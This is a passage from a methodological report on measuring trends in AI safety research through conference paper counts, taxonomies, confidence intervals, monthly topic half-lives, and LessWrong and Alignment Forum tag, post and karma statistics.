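Leaving out that work could by itself have changed the ranking. Silva's robustness group had at most six papers in 2020, so it would have needed 14 to 20 more to overtake interpretability. Even 20 papers would be less than 0.3% of the 6,946 in the study that year.

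Whether it changed the ranking depends on how the tracker treats the same papers. The tracker's summary describes unclear borders between safety and work on truthfulness, explainability and fairness, but gives no rule for vision models. The tracker can't have included all robustness research, because its 105 safety papers are only 0.8% of the papers accepted at the three conferences from 2020 to 2022, and attacks on image classifiers were a popular subject. Its classifier probably included some of that work. The labels and the model's reasoning are public, so a reader could settle this in an afternoon by looking up the robustness papers from those three years and counting how many are about image classifiers.

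The answer also affects Silva's conclusion that safety research turned from understanding models to attacking and constraining them. The groups concerned with attacks, defences, training and evaluation rose from 18% of safety papers in 2020 to 60% in 2025. Counting 20 vision papers as safety papers would raise the 2020 share from 6 of 34 papers to 26 of 54, or 48%. The 2025 share would also rise, by an amount that depends on how many such papers appeared that year. Some of the shift is surely real, since chat models gave people something new to attack, but some comes from counting attacks only when they target language models.

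CSET's *Exploring Clusters of Research in Three Areas of AI Safety* avoids this problem by treating robustness, including work on adversarial inputs, as one of its three areas. Researchers also disagree about where interpretability belongs. Silva matched 344 papers labelled "explainability" in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*. The first stage of Silva's classification put only 19.2% of them in safety and 44.5% in reliability, and split the rest almost evenly between ethics and general machine learning.

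### New, merged and renamed topics

A taxonomy reflects the interests of its time. Silva based one on agendas published in 2025 and applied it to papers going back to 2020. Every topic that was fashionable in 2025 has a category, but a topic that was fashionable in 2020 and had lost its name by 2025 may not. Its papers will then end up in a neighbouring category or outside safety altogether. A taxonomy like this shows the rise of current topics well but the decline of old ones poorly.

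Value alignment seems to be an example of this. It was the second-largest of Kirchner and colleagues' five groups in 2022, with 670 items, yet neither the tracker nor Silva has a category for it. Silva has a group named "scalable oversight and value learning", but the only topics inside it are scalable oversight and multi-agent safety. A paper on inferring human values from behaviour would have to go under one of those, or perhaps under alignment training. Someone who compared the 2022 groups with the 2026 categories would conclude that the topic had vanished, when its papers might only have been sorted under other labels.

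Merging topics also affects the totals. Silva's group "capability control and unlearning" contains only one topic, alignment training, so that topic's 398 papers probably include papers on unlearning. If so, a surge of interest in removing dangerous knowledge from models would look like growth in alignment training.

The number of papers in a broad category can also stay steady while their topics change completely. A reader of *I had Claude read every AI safety paper since 2020*, which introduced the citation-based database of nearly 4,000 papers, complained that the tag "adversarial robustness" was too broad. The reader wanted separate tags for several kinds of jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its safety training). Under the broad tag, jailbreak papers could replace papers on image classifiers one for one without changing the count.

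Adding categories as topics appear creates a different problem. Papers on a new topic are counted under related topics until someone gives it its own category. In the year it gets one, the new topic seems to appear suddenly and the related topics lose papers. The Shallow Review redraws its list each year, so any comparison between its editions has this problem. The tracker and Silva avoid it by applying a single list to all years.

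When a topic list changes, the best remedy is to label one set of papers under both versions. If 40 of the 100 papers in an old category move to a new one, the new list is enough to explain a 40% drop in the old category at the changeover.

### What a single label hides

Most topic totals count each paper under only one topic, so the totals add up to the number of papers. A paper that applies the methods of one topic to the problem of another therefore has to be assigned to one of the two. Silva's classifier could record a secondary topic, but the published totals use only the primary one.

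Suppose that 30 papers a year study deception by AI models. In the first year, 20 of them test models' behaviour and 10 look for signs of deception in their internal computations. By the fourth year the split is 5 and 25. If the classifier files the second kind under interpretability, the result depends on how the analyst counts:

| Method of counting | Deception papers, year 1 | Deception papers, year 4 | Change |
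|---|---|---|---|
| Primary label only | 20 | 5 | −75% |
| Half a paper to each topic | 25 | 17.5 | −30% |
| Every topic that applies | 30 | 30 | None |

Only the last row shows that interest in deception never fell. The first row reflects a real change in how people studied deception, but a reader who sees only the deception count would mistake that change for a loss of interest.

Counting a paper under every topic that applies makes the topic totals add up to more than the number of papers, and a classifier that assigns secondary labels freely will inflate the counts for popular topics. The Shallow Review still allows the same work to appear under several agendas.

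Giving each paper a single label is most likely to undercount small topics that draw on the methods of larger ones. A paper on detecting sabotage by a model could be labelled control, monitoring, safeguards or scalable oversight, and the last three categories are much bigger than control. Silva counted two papers as control because that was the best single label for them. The number that deal with control at all could be several times higher, and the secondary labels would give a first estimate of it.

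## Turning paper counts into trends

Whether a topic has gained or lost ground depends on how fast the field around it grew, so the yearly totals come first.

### Growth of the whole field

*How much of ML research is about AI safety?*, which tracks three conferences, and Silva's study of ten venues show similar growth, although their definitions of safety differ.

| Year | Tracker: safety papers | Share of accepted papers | Silva: safety papers | Share of accepted papers |
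|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 9 | 0.3% | – | – |
| 2020 | 26 | 0.7% | 34 | 0.5% |
| 2021 | 31 | 0.7% | 126 (2021 and 2022 together) | 0.7% |
| 2022 | 48 | 1.0% | see 2021 | see 2021 |
| 2023 | 101 | 1.5% | 160 | 1.5% |
| 2024 | 370 | 4.2% | 580 | 4.0% |
| 2025 | 744 | 6.1% | 1,282 | 6.4% |
| 2026, without NeurIPS | 999 | 8.3% | – | – |

The tracker's count of safety papers rose 111-fold between 2019 and 2026, the product of a 4.4-fold rise in all accepted papers and a 25-fold rise in safety's share of them. In Silva's data, the count rose 38-fold, with a 2.9-fold rise in accepted papers and a 13-fold rise in safety's share.

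The conferences were already growing before these datasets begin. *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (2026) reports that five leading AI conferences published 1,206 papers in 2014 and 12,026 in 2024, although one of the five did not meet in 2014. Ethics research has grown at roughly the same rate as the conferences. Silva found 318 ethics papers in 2020 and 1,213 in 2025, but their share of accepted papers stayed between 5% and 7%.

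Both datasets show the sharpest change between 2023 and 2024, when safety's share nearly tripled. It has kept rising since, but by a smaller factor each year.

The upward trend is more certain than the growth multiples. In every year, the share of papers that Silva's first stage kept was about 1.5 to 2 percentage points higher than the share the second stage confirmed. Silva concludes that the generous first stage did not create the trend, which is right about its direction. But if the gap was 1.5 points in both 2020 and 2025, the first-stage share rose fourfold, from about 2% to about 8%, while the confirmed share rose thirteenfold. Both shares rose by about six percentage points, which is the safer figure to quote.

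A broader definition also lowers the growth multiple. In ETO's data, American output grew by 66% from 2019 to 2024, German output by 139% and Chinese output by 365%, while the tracker's count grew 41-fold. ETO's definition probably already covered a large body of work in 2019.

### Interpretability grew and lost share

Silva's group of interpretability papers fell from 55.9% of safety papers in 2020 to 32.5% in 2025, but grew from 19 papers to about 417 (32.5% of 1,282).

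| Measure of interpretability research | 2020 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of papers | 19 | 417 | 22 times as many |
| Share of all accepted papers | 0.27% | 2.07% | 7.6 times as high |
| Share of safety papers | 55.9% | 32.5% | Down by 42% |

The number of interpretability papers shows whether research on the topic is shrinking, and it plainly is not. The topic's share of accepted papers is a better guide to whether it is growing faster than machine learning in general. Its share of safety papers is useful to a funder who wants to know how safety researchers divide their efforts, and it is the only one of the three measures that declines.

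The number of safety papers grew by an average factor of 2.07 a year between 2020 and 2025, so a topic had to more than double annually to keep a constant share of them. Interpretability papers grew by about 85% a year, compared with 24% for accepted papers overall, but their share of safety papers still fell by two-fifths.

Shares of one total must also add up to 100%, so when one topic's share grows, the combined share of the others must fall. The groups covering attacks, defences, training and evaluation grew from about 6 papers to about 770. Among the remaining safety papers, interpretability's share *rose* from 68% to 81%, partly because the share of agent foundations shrank.

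Comparing two topics directly avoids having to choose a total to measure them against. In 2020 there were about three interpretability papers for every paper in the fast-growing groups. By 2025 there was about one for every two. This supports Silva's conclusion that the field's emphasis moved towards attacking and constraining models. It doesn't support the idea that people stopped trying to understand them, because the annual number of interpretability papers also grew by about 400, nearly a third of the total increase of roughly 1,250.

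*A Genealogy of AI Safety*, a history of the field built from a table of dated events, includes yearly keyword counts of arXiv preprints. The count for mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out the algorithms inside a model, rose from about 34 in 2020 to 657 in 2025. This 19-fold increase is close to the 22-fold increase in Silva's conference papers.

The agreement between the two figures is more convincing because they come from different methods and cover different ranges of work. Some of the growth on arXiv may still come from authors adopting a newly popular name. The project also dropped "interpretability" on its own as a keyword because it matched too much general machine learning work.

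A topic's paper count can rise even as the topic moves out of safety research. The same project found 25 arXiv papers on RLHF in 2021 and 1,777 in 2025, and attributes the rise to RLHF becoming standard practice in machine learning. Most of the researchers were probably using the method without any interest in safety.

### How much can 34 papers show?

A share based on 34 papers could easily have come out differently. For some of the study's other proportions, Silva reports a range called the Wilson 95% interval. For an observed share *p* among *n* papers, its two ends are

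[*p* + *z*²/(2*n*) ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/(4*n*²))] / (1 + *z*²/*n*),

with *z* = 1.96 for a 95% interval. For interpretability in 2020, *p* is 19/34, or 0.559, and *z*²/*n* is 0.113. The calculation then runs as follows:

- midpoint: (0.559 + 0.056) / 1.113 = 0.553
- margin: 1.96 × 0.0899 / 1.113 = 0.158
- interval: 39.5% to 71.1%

For 2025, with 417 papers out of 1,282, the interval is only 30.0% to 35.1%. The two ranges don't overlap, so chance is a poor explanation for the fall. The size of the fall is much less certain, since a standard way of combining the two intervals gives a range of 7 to 39 percentage points.

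Calculating sampling error is reasonable even for a study that covers every accepted paper, when the conferences reject most submissions. Another set of reviewers would have accepted a somewhat different set of papers, so the accepted papers are one of several outcomes that the same research activity could have produced. The formula assumes that papers are independent, but one group may submit four related papers in the same year, so the real uncertainty is somewhat larger than the calculated interval.

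Wilson's formula is especially useful when a count is zero, because the usual textbook formula then gives a range with no width. For example, Silva found that none of 2,182 safety papers named Black or African-diaspora communities, which gives a Wilson interval of 0 to 0.18%. A zero is far weaker evidence in a year with few papers. The tracker had nine safety papers in 2019, so a topic with none of them could have had an underlying share of up to 30%.

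Small early counts make it hard to tell whether a topic is new. *How much of ML research is about AI safety?* describes work on scheming and deception as having appeared "essentially from zero" after the early years. But the tracker has only 114 safety papers for 2019 to 2022, and at the topic's 1.5% share of the whole dataset, fewer than two of them would have been about it. Its absence from the early counts is therefore not a good reason to think the topic is new. A better reason is that it concerns models that hardly existed in 2019.

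The small number of papers in the starting year also makes the tracker's 25-fold increase in share imprecise. Nine papers out of 2,701 is compatible with an underlying share between 0.17% and 0.63%, so the increase could be anywhere from 13-fold to 48-fold. Combining 2020, 2021 and 2022 gives a steadier starting point of 105 papers out of 13,341, or 0.8%. Safety's share had grown about 11-fold from that level by 2026.

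None of these intervals accounts for misclassified papers, as Silva points out, and misclassification is the bigger worry for interpretability. If we count 20 robustness papers on image classifiers from 2020 as safety papers, as supposed earlier, and add the same proportion of accepted papers for 2025 (58 papers), interpretability's share would go from 35.2% in 2020 to 31.1% in 2025. The fall would be 4 percentage points instead of 23, and chance could easily explain it. The number of interpretability papers would still grow 22-fold.

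### Do topics fade within a month?

Yearly data on conference papers gives six or eight points per topic, too few to show a short-lived fashion. *Paper Espresso* (Du, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses monthly data instead. It uses a language model to label papers that users of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data, pick out as notable. It covered 13,388 papers over 35 months, about 2% to 3% of what appeared on arXiv, so its figures measure what caught people's attention more than what researchers produced.

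They describe each topic's path with several indicators:

- The monthly proportion is *p*ₜ = *c*ₜ / *N*ₜ, where *c*ₜ is the number of papers with the topic's label in month *t* and *N*ₜ is the number of labels that all papers received that month. Papers have about three labels each, so even a topic that appeared on every paper would only reach about one-third.
- The peak is the highest monthly proportion that the topic ever reached.
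- The decline ratio is the average proportion over the latest three months, divided by the peak. Despite the name, a *low* ratio means a large decline.
- The slope is the average monthly change in the proportion over the latest six months, taken from a straight line fitted to those months. A slope of 0.001 means a gain of a tenth of a percentage point each month.
- The half-life is the number of months from the peak until the proportion falls to half the peak. Du and colleagues calculated it for topics with at least 15 papers and four active months.

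They used the indicators to place topics on the "hype cycle", a chart of how enthusiasm for new technologies rises, collapses and recovers. A topic belongs in the "Trough of Disillusionment" if, for example, its decline ratio is below 0.65 and its slope is no higher than 0.0003. Their analysis placed large language models in the trough, even though the number of papers about them was still increasing, and mechanistic interpretability on the stable "Plateau of Productivity".

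Their most striking result is that the median topic took eight months to reach its peak and one month to fall to half of it. If researchers really moved on that quickly, anyone who relied on annual surveys would nearly always find out too late.

A topic in which nothing changes can produce the same pattern. The following test is an original calculation and does not come from *Paper Espresso*. Imagine a topic with a constant average of three papers a month for 35 months, where the actual number varies by chance. The Poisson distribution, the standard model for counts of independent events, gives the probability of *k* papers in a month as

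*P*(*k*) = *e*⁻³ 3*ᵏ* / *k*!

The probability of seven papers or fewer in one month is 0.988, so the probability that all 35 months stay at or below seven is 0.988³⁵, or 0.66. The probability that they all stay at or below six is only 0.30. The busiest month will therefore typically have about seven papers, more than twice the average.

There is a 0.65 probability that three or fewer papers appear in the next month, which is less than half of seven. The topic would then have a half-life of one month, even though interest in it never changed.

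The effect is stronger for smaller topics and almost disappears for large ones.

| Constant average per month | Total over 35 months | Typical busiest month | Chance of half that or less in the next month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.43 papers | 15 | 2 | 93% |
| 3 papers | 105 | 7 | 65% |
| 30 papers | 1,050 | 42 | About 5% |

Most of the topics in Du and colleagues' data are small. The 6,673 topics average about six papers each, and a topic can meet the 15-paper minimum with less than one paper every two months.

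A slow rise followed by a sudden fall also appears when a topic's underlying publication rate is steady. The busiest month is equally likely to come at any time, so the time from the start of the data to that month will typically be about half the period covered. The next month will usually be close to average. The decline ratio also shows a decline where there is none, because it compares a recent average with the busiest month on record. For the steady topic with an average of three papers a month, the busiest month would typically have seven, giving a ratio of 3/7, or 0.43. With a slope near zero, that ratio puts the topic in the Trough of Disillusionment.

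The calculation doesn't prove that AI topics last. Some surely do collapse, and a monthly series could detect that. But a median half-life of one month isn't evidence of rapid decline until someone compares it with the half-life that steady topics of the same size would produce. Longer half-lives need the same comparison. Du and colleagues found a half-life of seven months for instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow instructions, but a large topic would stay above half its peak for a long time without being unusually durable.

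Counting papers over longer intervals reduces the problem. The steady topic averages nine papers a quarter and typically has 14 in its best quarter. The chance that the next quarter has seven or fewer is still 32%, so a single bad quarter is poor evidence that a topic has faded.

### Incomplete years and late papers

The last point on a chart is often the least complete, though it tends to attract the most attention. The tracker's 2026 figures don't include NeurIPS, which was the largest of the three conferences in 2025, with about 5,286 papers according to *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research* (2026).

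The published total of accepted papers fell by 2%, from 12,249 in 2025 to 11,979 in 2026, but the 2026 total covers only ICLR and ICML. By Silva's counts, those two conferences accepted about 7,000 papers in 2025, so their output rose by about 70% in a year. A topic that grew at the same rate would seem to have shrunk slightly if its papers were counted the same way as the published totals.

The same problem affects counts of safety papers. According to *How much of ML research is about AI safety?*, safety papers make up a similar share of the papers at all three conferences. If that was true in 2025, ICLR and ICML would have published about 430 of that year's 744 safety papers. The count at those two conferences would then have more than doubled, from about 430 to 999, whereas the published totals rose by only 34%.

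Dividing by accepted papers removes much of this error, because the missing conference drops out of both numbers. It doesn't correct for a topic being unusually popular at the missing venue. The mix of venues also changes from year to year, even when the data is complete. *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research* reports that ICLR accepted 198 papers in 2017 and had grown about nineteenfold by 2025. Its mix of topics therefore now has more weight in any combined total. NAACL, one of the language-processing conferences in Silva's study, did not meet in 2020 or 2023, so a topic popular there would dip in those years.

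A study of 22 conferences shows how far an incomplete year can distort growth rates. Xue, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Dimensional Knowledge Profiling with Large-Scale Literature Database and Hierarchical Retrieval*, measured each topic's recent growth as

(*N*₂₀₂₅ / *N*₂₀₂₃)^½ − 1,

where *N* is the number of papers on the topic in that year. But they had collected only part of 2025. Their database has 20,944 papers for 2023, 25,538 for 2024 and 18,145 for 2025. A topic that held a constant share of the database would therefore appear to shrink by about 7% a year. The error varies between fields. For a topic confined to computer vision conferences it would be about 20% a year, and for one confined to systems and security conferences, where the database has just 36 papers for 2025, about 72%.

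Xue and colleagues report that older subjects such as machine translation have levelled off or declined, and that safety and robustness have some of the steepest growth. The missing papers make any decline look worse, so the levelling off and declines need checking against complete data. The missing papers also make growth look smaller, so the recent growth in safety research is more credible.

Growth since 2020 is harder to judge from the same database because its early coverage is incomplete too. It contains 264 papers from the core machine learning conferences for 2020, while Silva collected 3,669 from just three of those conferences. This gap would make almost every machine learning topic seem to grow sharply in 2021.

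Even the count for a complete year reflects earlier work. ICLR takes submissions in the autumn before the conference, ICML in about January and NeurIPS in about May, so most of the research behind the tracker's 2026 papers took place in 2025. The jump between 2023 and 2024 reflects what people worked on from roughly early 2023 to spring 2024, soon after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. Papers rejected once or twice before acceptance reflect even older work. Submission deadlines are therefore more useful than conference dates for linking a change in a topic to a particular event, since conference dates can be off by most of a year.

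### Changes in who publishes

A topic's share can also change because different people have started publishing. The tracker's builders searched safety papers for connections to safety organisations and funders. They found connections in five of the nine papers from 2019, and in 150 (16%) of the 954 papers from 2026 whose text they could retrieve.

Papers with a connection to the organisations increased 30-fold, while papers without one increased about 200-fold, from 4 to about 800. *How much of ML research is about AI safety?* calls the organisations' share "slightly shrinking", which seems too mild. The 2019 share is almost useless by itself, because its Wilson interval runs from 27% to 81%. But about 600 papers in the whole dataset had a connection, including roughly 450 of the 1,350 from before 2026, and that third is about twice the 2026 share.

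The search method may explain some of the drop. The builders estimate that they missed about 10% of affiliations, and correcting for that would raise the 2026 figure only to about 17%. But their search used a fixed list of names, so it will also miss newer groups, and *A Genealogy of AI Safety* records 24 organisations founded in 2024 alone. Even so, the search would have to have missed a great many papers for the true share to still be a third.

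The ranking of organisations depends on how the builders assign credit. If they credit each paper only to the organisation presumed to have led it, the top three are MATS (a fellowship programme for new safety researchers) with 48 papers, Mila (a Montreal research institute) with 46 and Google DeepMind with 42. If they count every affiliation, Google DeepMind has 107 papers, OpenAI 74 and Anthropic 51. If a company's researchers moved from leading papers to advising outside teams, its count would fall under the first rule but might not under the second.

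Newcomers can reduce a topic's share of papers even if nobody changes subject. Suppose, using invented percentages, that organisations on the list always devote 40% of their safety papers to interpretability and everyone else always devotes 10%. The listed organisations produced five-ninths of safety papers in 2019, so interpretability would have made up 27% of that year's total. Their proportion was 16% in 2026, so interpretability would have made up 15%, a fall of almost half.

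One can check for this by calculating the trend separately for each group. If interpretability's share is steady among both established organisations and newcomers, the overall fall comes from the changing mix of authors. A fall within the established organisations would be better evidence that researchers were turning away from the topic. Anyone can make this comparison from the tracker's data, at least for the larger topics. The smaller ones have too few papers to divide; control, for instance, has nine in eight years.

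## Counting posts and tags on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum

Posts on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum reflect changes of interest much sooner than conference papers do, and readers tag many of the posts by topic. Counting those tags is probably the quickest way to see a topic rise or fall, but the counts also depend on how people use the tags, which has changed over the years.

### Who can post, and how tags and karma work

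LessWrong is open to the public and covers much besides AI. The Alignment Forum, which opened in 2018, is more selective. According to the forum's *Welcome & FAQ!*, only about 50 to 100 members could post there without review in 2021. Everyone else can post on LessWrong, where a member may promote the post to the Alignment Forum, or submit it to the Alignment Forum and wait up to three days for a decision. In the discussion of *The Alignment Forum should have more transparent membership*, an administrator says that the forum rarely accepts applications and prefers to invite people.

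The two sites share a database, and every Alignment Forum post automatically appears on LessWrong, so adding their totals would count those posts twice. An Alignment Forum count covers posts that a small group of established researchers wrote or promoted, while a LessWrong count also includes posts by newcomers and amateurs.

A tag is a topic label on a post. According to LessWrong's *Tagging FAQ*, any user can create a tag or apply one to any post. Applying a tag counts as a vote that it is relevant. Other users can vote for or against it, and the post keeps the tag as long as the votes add up to more than zero. Votes from users with a high reputation carry more weight, so one established user can remove a tag that has only a newcomer's vote. LessWrong's staff also review new tags, sometimes rename, merge or split them, and can overrule a vote. A topic's count can therefore change without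 any new posts.

Karma is the score from readers' votes on a post or comment. Established users' votes count for more, so a high score mainly means that those users thought others should read the post, though they may have disagreed with it. The EA Forum, which serves the effective altruism movement (people trying to work out how to do the most good), lets readers vote separately on whether they appreciate a comment and whether they agree with it. Only the first vote affects karma. LessWrong's team built this feature first.

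### How to count a tag

1. Fetch the posts and record the date. For *EA EDA* (2024), a study of topics on the EA Forum, the author used the site's programming interface (API) on 6 May 2024 to download every post, and then all comments on the posts from 2023. The data lacked anything that users had deleted by then.
2. Fix the list of tags before looking at any trend. LessWrong has two tags called "information theory", with different capital letters, and small "AI Safety" and "AI Alignment" tags alongside its main AI tag. Someone counting iterated amplification has to decide whether to include "factored cognition", a closely related idea.
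3. Count each post once, even if it appears on both forums or has several of the chosen tags. Put link posts, which mainly point to something published elsewhere, in a separate column. If the same study also counts papers, a post that links to a paper would otherwise count twice.
4. Group the posts by the year in which their authors published them. The year in which someone added the tag is a different date, and worth keeping too.
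5. Divide each year's count by all AI posts from that year to get the topic's share.
6. As with papers, read random samples of posts with the tag and of AI posts without it, from both early and late years.

### What people have counted so far

These totals come from LessWrong's list of tags on 22 August 2026. The shares are calculated from them, assuming that every post on the topic also has the AI tag.

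| Tag | Posts | Share of all 20,017 AI posts |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 1,493 | 7.5% |
| AI control | 771 | 3.9% |
| Inner alignment | 433 | 2.2% |
| Corrigibility | 216 | 1.1% |
| Debate | 150 | 0.7% |
| Iterated amplification | 72 | 0.4% |

Inner alignment is the problem of making sure a trained model pursues the goal its training was meant to instil. In debate, AI systems argue against each other so that a person can judge a question that would otherwise be too hard. Iterated amplification starts with a weak but aligned AI system, uses it to help build a slightly stronger one, and repeats the process.

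These totals cover the whole life of the site and can fall only if someone removes a tag or a post, so they can't show that a topic has declined. LessWrong's list has no yearly figures, and there seems to be no published yearly series for any of the six tags.

The totals show that a topic's apparent size depends heavily on the source. AI control has about half as many posts as interpretability, but the three-conference tracker found 9 papers on control and 657 on interpretability. Part of the gap exists because the tracker gives each paper only one topic, while a post can have many tags. That could hardly explain all of it, and control researchers probably do much of their writing on forums.

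Scalable oversight has only 59 posts on LessWrong, compared with 164 papers in the tracker. This is partly because LessWrong has separate tags for debate and iterated amplification, which are both methods of scalable oversight.

In *So, geez there's a lot of AI content these days* (2022), LessWrong's team counted posts over time under the site's six "core tags", which are broad categories such as AI, rationality and world modelling. In 2021, no core tag covered more than 30% of posts. The number of AI posts rose sharply from April 2022, while the monthly numbers for most other core tags stayed about the same, so their share of posts fell.

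The author suggests several causes for the surge: two gloomy essays by the prominent AI risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, impressive new models from Google and OpenAI, and training programmes that had begun to bring in full-time researchers. The count can't separate these causes because they all took effect at around the same time.

*EA EDA* tracked individual topics' share of posts through 2023, using a 21-day moving window. AI safety became the most common topic in March and stayed there. Animal welfare rose from 7.9% of posts to 13.9% over the year, and global health and development from 9.9% to 14.7%. The author couldn't tell whether interest in these two causes had recovered or whether posts about them always increase during the charitable giving season. Data from 2024 would help settle that. Total posting on the forum also declined during 2023, so part of each rise in share may have come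 from the smaller total.

The shares of posts with a given tag on LessWrong and the EA Forum aren't directly comparable because the forums have different tagging guidelines. LessWrong tells users not to bother tagging posts that touch on a topic only in passing. The EA Forum's draft guidelines recommend a tag if the post or its comments contain a substantial discussion of the topic, which can be as short as one paragraph.

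### Iterated amplification, year by year

Anyone can build a yearly series for a small tag by hand. As of 7 February 2026, LessWrong's *Iterated Amplification* (2020) lists 62 posts with their dates, authors, karma and comments. Paul Christiano, who developed the method, is listed as the author of 17. The table below is this report's own tally of the list.

| Year | Posts | Posts by others | Karma of all posts | Comments on all posts |
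|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 21 | 13 | 982 | 342 |
| 2019 | 14 | 5 | 467 | 116 |
| 2020 | 9 | 9 | 794 | 144 |
| 2021 | 6 | 6 | 323 | 36 |
| 2022 | 7 | 7 | 190 | 27 |
| 2023 | 3 | 3 | 51 | 12 |
| 2024 | 1 | 1 | 4 | 23 |
| 2025 | 1 | 1 | 6 | 0 |

The number of posts fell from 21 in 2018 to one in 2025. The topic's share of AI posts must have fallen even faster after the 2022 surge, but calculating it would require yearly totals for the AI tag.

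Some of the later posts are only loosely about the method. Of the 18 posts from 2021 onwards, five name it in their titles. Others are general surveys of alignment research or discuss interpretability, and a strict reader might remove several of them.

The end of the series is also uncertain because LessWrong's total for the tag was 72 in August 2026, ten more than the number of posts on the February list. Users may have written ten new posts or tagged ten old ones, or the total may include posts that the list omits. If all ten were new, 2026 would already be the topic's busiest year since 2019. This table is therefore not enough to conclude that the topic is dead without checking those ten posts.

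### Where a false trend can come from

Many tags were created after the posts they cover. The iterated amplification tag dates from 14 July 2020, according to its edit history on the AI Alignment Forum (2020), and 40 of its 62 posts are older. In *Tagging Open Call / Discussion Thread*, LessWrong staff invited volunteers to go through existing posts and add whatever tags felt right. These volunteers decide with hindsight what an old post was about. They may also never create a tag for a topic that had already faded, especially as LessWrong recommends finding at least three good posts, preferably by different authors, before creating one. A list of tags therefore probably misses some topics that people dropped early.

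Late tags are fairly easy to spot. A tag's edit history gives its date, and the log for LessWrong's *Iterated Amplification* tag shows when users applied it to each post. Editors also tend to add tags in batches. One Christmas, an editor added more than 20 entries to LessWrong's index, including "deceptive alignment" and "agent foundations", and remarked that the past year had brought many important new tags. If several topics seem to grow quickly in the year they received their tags, searching older posts for the same terms will show whether the growth is real.

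Uneven tagging is harder to detect, because the evidence lies in posts without the tag. Volunteers working through old material may label the memorable posts and skip the rest, and LessWrong tells them they needn't tag poor ones. This may have happened with iterated amplification, where only one of the 40 tagged posts from before the tag existed has fewer than 10 karma, compared with six of the 22 since. If taggers passed over minor early posts, the real decline was steeper than the table suggests. But the older posts may also have more karma because they have had longer to collect votes and many came from well-known authors.

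The AI tag, which determines the total, can be applied unevenly too. LessWrong's *The Core Tags* said moderators would decide which core tags applied to every post, but the *Tagging FAQ* said volunteers needn't worry about adding core tags to old posts. Early posts with a topic tag but no AI tag would be in the topic's count but missing from the total, which would inflate the topic's early share and create a false decline. Including every post with any AI-related tag in the total would avoid most of this problem.

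If users apply more tags to each post over the years, nearly every topic's share will rise. A quick way to check for this is to calculate the average number of tags per post for each year.

Changes to a site's rules can affect many topics at once. In August 2021, the Alignment Forum made it easier for non-members to submit posts. In January 2023, LessWrong started promoting rationality and world modelling on its front page to balance the large number of AI posts. A change like this affects how many people see a post, so it should show up first in karma and comments, as a jump or drop across unrelated topics soon afterwards.

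The effect of a new rule can be hard to isolate even when its date is known. In early 2023 the EA Forum moved posts about the movement itself off its front page. Comments fell sharply in the following months, but the forum had just been through a wave of arguments about the collapse of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange whose founder had been one of the movement's main donors. *EA EDA* attributes the fall mostly to people tiring of those arguments, though the data would look much the same if the new rule had caused it.

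On a small topic, one prolific author can make the post count rise and then fall. Christiano published 16 of his 17 posts on iterated amplification between 1 November 2018 and 6 February 2019. The AI Alignment Forum had just launched with three series of posts, due to appear daily for six to eight weeks, so the timing of the peak depended a good deal on the publishing schedule. Posts by everyone else rose from five in 2019 to nine in 2020, then numbered six or seven in each of the next two years. Their lasting decline began in 2023, whereas the full count began to fall in 2019.

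The number of authors follows a similar pattern to the number of posts. At least 11 people wrote posts with this tag in 2018, at least seven in 2020 and six in 2021. *EA EDA* found that a small number of users also wrote a large share of the EA Forum's posts and comments, so it makes sense to count authors for any topic.

Authors can also move to arXiv, a company website or social media, which removes their work from the forum count. A growing proportion of link posts is one sign of this. A better test is to list the main authors from the topic's peak year and look up what they have published since. *How do I get started in AI Alignment research?*, on the AI Alignment Forum, still recommends Christiano's series on iterated amplification, and a reader complained in the comments that his work "now extends far beyond IDA" (iterated distillation and amplification, another name for the method).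 The comment suggests that he had moved on to related questions, which a count of this tag would miss.

Conversely, if researchers who used to publish only papers start summarising them on LessWrong, the topic will seem to grow there even if they are doing no more research than before. Kirchner and colleagues used forum posts to check a fall in their arXiv count. This kind of comparison works best when one can follow the same people in both places.

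### Posts, comments and karma measure different things

Post counts measure how much people wrote about a topic, comments measure how much discussion followed, and karma measures what readers wanted others to see. In *EA EDA*, AI safety had the most posts of any topic in 2023 but came third for both comments and karma. Posts about the effective altruism movement itself drew the most comments, and three of the ten most discussed topics were kinds of criticism of it.

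The three measures can also move in opposite directions. Between 2019 and 2020, the number of posts on iterated amplification fell by 36%, while their comments rose by 24% and their karma by 70%. One post, "An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI", received 220 of the 794 karma points in 2020. Without that post, karma still rose by 23%, but comments fell slightly. Its readers may have been interested in any of the 11 proposals.

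One post in the table accounts for all 23 comments in 2024. The post is a question about why AI systems weaker than human-level intelligence couldn't solve alignment, and it has only 4 points of karma. A 2019 post about the launch of a training course has 67 points and one comment. People often reply to a question because they think it is based on a mistake, and often upvote an announcement without having anything to add.

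Karma is especially hard to compare across years. A site with more users produces more votes, and users' votes count for more as their own karma grows, so the same enthusiasm can produce a higher score in later years. Votes and comments can also arrive long after a post appears, and most datasets count them in the year the post was published. Ranking each topic against others from the same year, or calculating its share of that year's karma, is more reliable. It helps to say whether the figure includes comments. On the EA Forum in 2023, the average post received 4.55 times as much karma as the average comment, but there were 6.94 times as many comments as posts, so comments received about one and a half times as much karma in total.

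None of these measures shows how much research took place. LessWrong estimates that the 62 posts on the iterated amplification list take between one and 59 minutes to read, but each counts as one post. Seven of them are questions to other users. A year of experiments may lead to fewer posts than an afternoon's argument.

A rise in posts on a subject doesn't necessarily mean that each post gets more attention. One reader told LessWrong's team that he read almost none of the AI content because there was now so much of it. He added that most posts don't cite earlier work, so he couldn't tell whether an author had a new idea or had reinvented an old one. A post count includes both as activity on the topic.

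Subjects on which anyone can have an opinion also get more attention on forums. *EA EDA* points out that it is much easier to write a quick opinion about AI than to assess the statistics in a trial of a nutrition programme, and that some influential people in effective altruism hardly post at all. The same bias would affect a comparison between alignment topics. A difficult proof about corrigibility might get two comments, while a broad argument about whether AI systems would resist correction could attract hundreds from people who will never work on the subject.

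## Using citations to see whether work on a topic continues

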